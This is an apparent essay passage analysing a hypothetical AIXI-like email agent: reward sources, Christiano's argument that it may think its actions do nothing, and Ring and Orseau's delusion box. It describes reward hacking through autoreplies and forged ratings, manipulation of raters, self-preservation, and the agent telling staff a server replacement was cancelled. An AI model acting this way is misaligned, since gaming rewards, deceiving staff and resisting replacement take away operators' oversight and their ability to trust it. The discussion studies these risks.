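The agent must also vary its messages independently of the situation. If it offers discounts only to customers who have asked about prices, it will see that discounts often precede sales, but many of those customers might have bought anyway. It could measure the effect of the discounts by sending them to a random half of those customers. Reading more old mail wouldn't reveal that effect if the previous staff followed the same rule.

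### What the reward can teach

Each of the three possible rewards is easy to record, but none is quite the same as a good message.

| Source of the reward | Likely delay | How a bad message could earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's rating | Minutes to hours | It sounds right to an operator who doesn't know the facts |
| A reply | Hours to days | It confuses or annoys the recipient enough to answer |
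| A sale | Weeks | It promises something the company can't deliver |

A sale is the hardest signal to fake by accident but the slowest to arrive. If it takes 30 days, the agent will have sent 6,000 other messages by then, and it has to work out which messages led to the sale. A customer's name in the order makes this fairly easy for AIXI or a language model, but the original message would have dropped out of MC-AIXI-CTW's context thousands of messages before the sale.

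Even simple good-or-bad ratings provide 34,000 bits, more than the minimum of 10,000 needed to identify the arbitrary goal in the previous section. A language model needs far fewer, because it already encodes roughly what people mean by a helpful reply. More ratings can't correct the operator's own mistakes, such as never checking whether delivery dates are right, and this is a bigger limit than the number of rewards.

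AIXI can learn some things without an operator. In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Armstrong suggests that naturally occurring situations might train AIXI in skills such as self-preservation. A small example would be a mail provider that suspends an account for an hour after a burst of messages. The agent receives no reward during the suspension, so it can learn to send messages more slowly without knowing that the account is its own.

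### Would AIXI believe that its mail matters?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that a physical approximation of AIXI might conclude that its actions have no effect. He imagines an agent in an indestructible box with one input wire and one output wire, in a universe with simple laws. For the email agent, the wires carry incoming and outgoing mail. Two kinds of environment program explain the agent's history equally well:

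- **Model 1:** The agent's actions determine the signal on the output wire. Everything else follows physical law.
- **Model 2:** The program ignores the agent's actions. Everything follows physical law, including the computer that runs the agent, so the simulated computer produces the same outgoing mail by itself.

Model 2 is shorter because it doesn't have to specify where the agent's actions enter the world. Christiano estimates the difference at around 10,000 bits, which would make Model 2 about $2^{10{,}000}$ times as likely.

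This matters because there are many models of intermediate length. If Models 1 and 2 were the only ones, the agent would act on Model 1, since in Model 2 every action leads to the same reward. Christiano's example of an intermediate model is a version of Model 2 with one exception, in which a particular string of 19 bits brings a large reward. If the exception takes 100 bits to describe, this model is still $2^{9{,}900}$ times as likely as Model 1. The agent would try the string, get nothing, and move on to the next such hypothesis. Typing every 19-bit string would fill only about 250 messages, but typing every 40-bit string would fill a billion, or 15,000 years of mail.

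One commenter replied that these models should cancel out, because every model that gives a bonus for a string has an equally long counterpart that gives a penalty. Christiano considers exact cancellation extremely unlikely. Limits on the reward can also make the possible bonus larger than the possible penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent currently averages 0.2, a bonus can add 0.8 but a penalty can subtract only 0.2, so trying the string still looks worthwhile.

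Another commenter objected that some inputs clearly favour Model 1. If the agent receives its own output back as input, "it repeats what I send" is a very short explanation. This often happens with email, since replies quote the original message. Christiano answered that a simulation of the universe already includes the agent's computer, so Model 2 predicts the quotation without any extra assumption.

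That answer depends on whether an environment program can compute what the agent will do. No environment program can do this for AIXI. One exists for an approximation, but it may be too slow for the agent to run.

Christiano thinks this limitation might stop an approximate agent from favouring Model 2, though he doesn't expect it to. The agent can easily check Model 1 against its own output, but it can check Model 2 for only a few bits. If it treats every unchecked bit as a coin flip, Model 2 loses its 10,000-bit advantage after 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, which is a quarter of one message. But he thinks a good reasoner shouldn't penalise a theory so heavily just for being hard to check. People believe that physics governs their brains without having simulated one. An agent that could observe its own hardware would also have direct evidence for Model 2.

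A source of true randomness would be a more dependable remedy. Suppose one letter in each message comes from a physical random process that no program can predict, and each message comes back quoted in a reply. Model 1 receives the letter as part of the agent's action, but Model 2 has to predict it without that input and loses about 4.8 bits each time. At 200 messages a day, the 10,000-bit advantage would disappear in about 11 days. The random letters would also rule out any intermediate model that ignores the agent's ordinary messages.

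Only a milder version of Christiano's argument applies to MC-AIXI-CTW, which has no hypotheses about physics or computers. Trees whose predictions don't depend on the agent's actions are smaller and start with more weight, and if the agent's first messages are gibberish that nobody answers, the evidence will favour those trees too. A language model doesn't weight environment programs by length, and it was trained on many exchanges in which a message had an effect, so it is unlikely to predict that sending mail does nothing.

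### Getting the reward without doing the job

The opposite worry is that the agent's mail could have too much effect on its reward. Hutter recognised early on that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it. He regards this as a problem with any intelligence greater than ours, not with AIXI in particular.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a more direct method. They give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can change the agent's inputs before they reach it. In each cycle, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box. An agent that maximises reward can program the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 every time.

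Let $P$ be the agent's probability that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least $P$. If it doesn't, it expects at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the maximum. Using the box is therefore certain to be better once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that gets more reward from its job may need more evidence that the box exists before it switches. An agent whose reward averages 0.8 will switch by the time it is 83% sure, and one whose reward averages 0.2 will switch by the time it is 56% sure.

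An email server offers several things that work like a delusion box. If replies earn reward, the agent can write to addresses that answer automatically. If it sends 200 messages a day and people answer 10% of them, it earns 20 rewards from real correspondence, but it could earn 200 from automatic replies. If the operator's ratings arrive by email, the agent may be able to forge them. These tricks need little intelligence. Even MC-AIXI-CTW could find a pattern as short-range as an immediate automatic reply, if it could address a message.

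Changing the goal doesn't necessarily help. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent rewarded for correct predictions would also use the box, to feed itself predictable inputs. On an email server, it might subscribe to many identical daily notices. They found that only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid relying on the box, because made-up inputs teach it nothing about the world. Such an agent would read its mail to learn from it, but it would have no particular reason to answer customers well.

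Hutter expected AIXI to resist tampering with its reward when the reward serves its survival, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term damage. An email agent's reward is not connected to its survival in this way. Ring and Orseau also point out that the drug comparison is misleading, because the reward-maximising agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its input alone. It can still reason and receive information about the world.

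Commenters in the *Siren worlds* thread disagreed about what would happen next. The one with the server plan thought that AIXI would keep pressing its own reward button until the electricity ran out, because it has no concept of its own body. Another replied that any agent that plans for the future will try to protect its future reward. Ring and Orseau's second result supports the reply, at least under their assumptions. If the environment can alter the agent's code, and the agent can set its own reward to the maximum, then its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. Their argument covers a simple case where the only alternative to the original code is a program that does nothing useful.

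The email agent wouldn't need to know that it is a program to behave this way. If past discussions about replacing the server were followed by interruptions in its reward, it could learn to prevent such discussions, perhaps by telling the staff that the replacement had been cancelled.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review the argument that agents like AIXI would seek power over people to control their own reward, and present a variant of AIXI that learns not to. Any such solution is hard to apply to an email agent, because the agent's job is to influence people. A designer can't remove every incentive to affect the outside world without also removing the incentive to write a persuasive message.

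Armstrong's post suggests a cruder precaution, limiting the search. If an AI optimises over all possible futures for the one that looks best to a human judge, it will tend to find one that exploits the judge's mistakes. Armstrong calculates that 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to only about 33 million futures, few enough that a highly deceptive one is unlikely to be among them, provided that none of the decisions brings in another optimiser. A six-character message in free text already has more possibilities than that. The agent that chooses among 16 standard replies has very little room to deceive anyone, and its version of the task is also the only one on which MC-AIXI-CTW had a good chance of learning anything useful.
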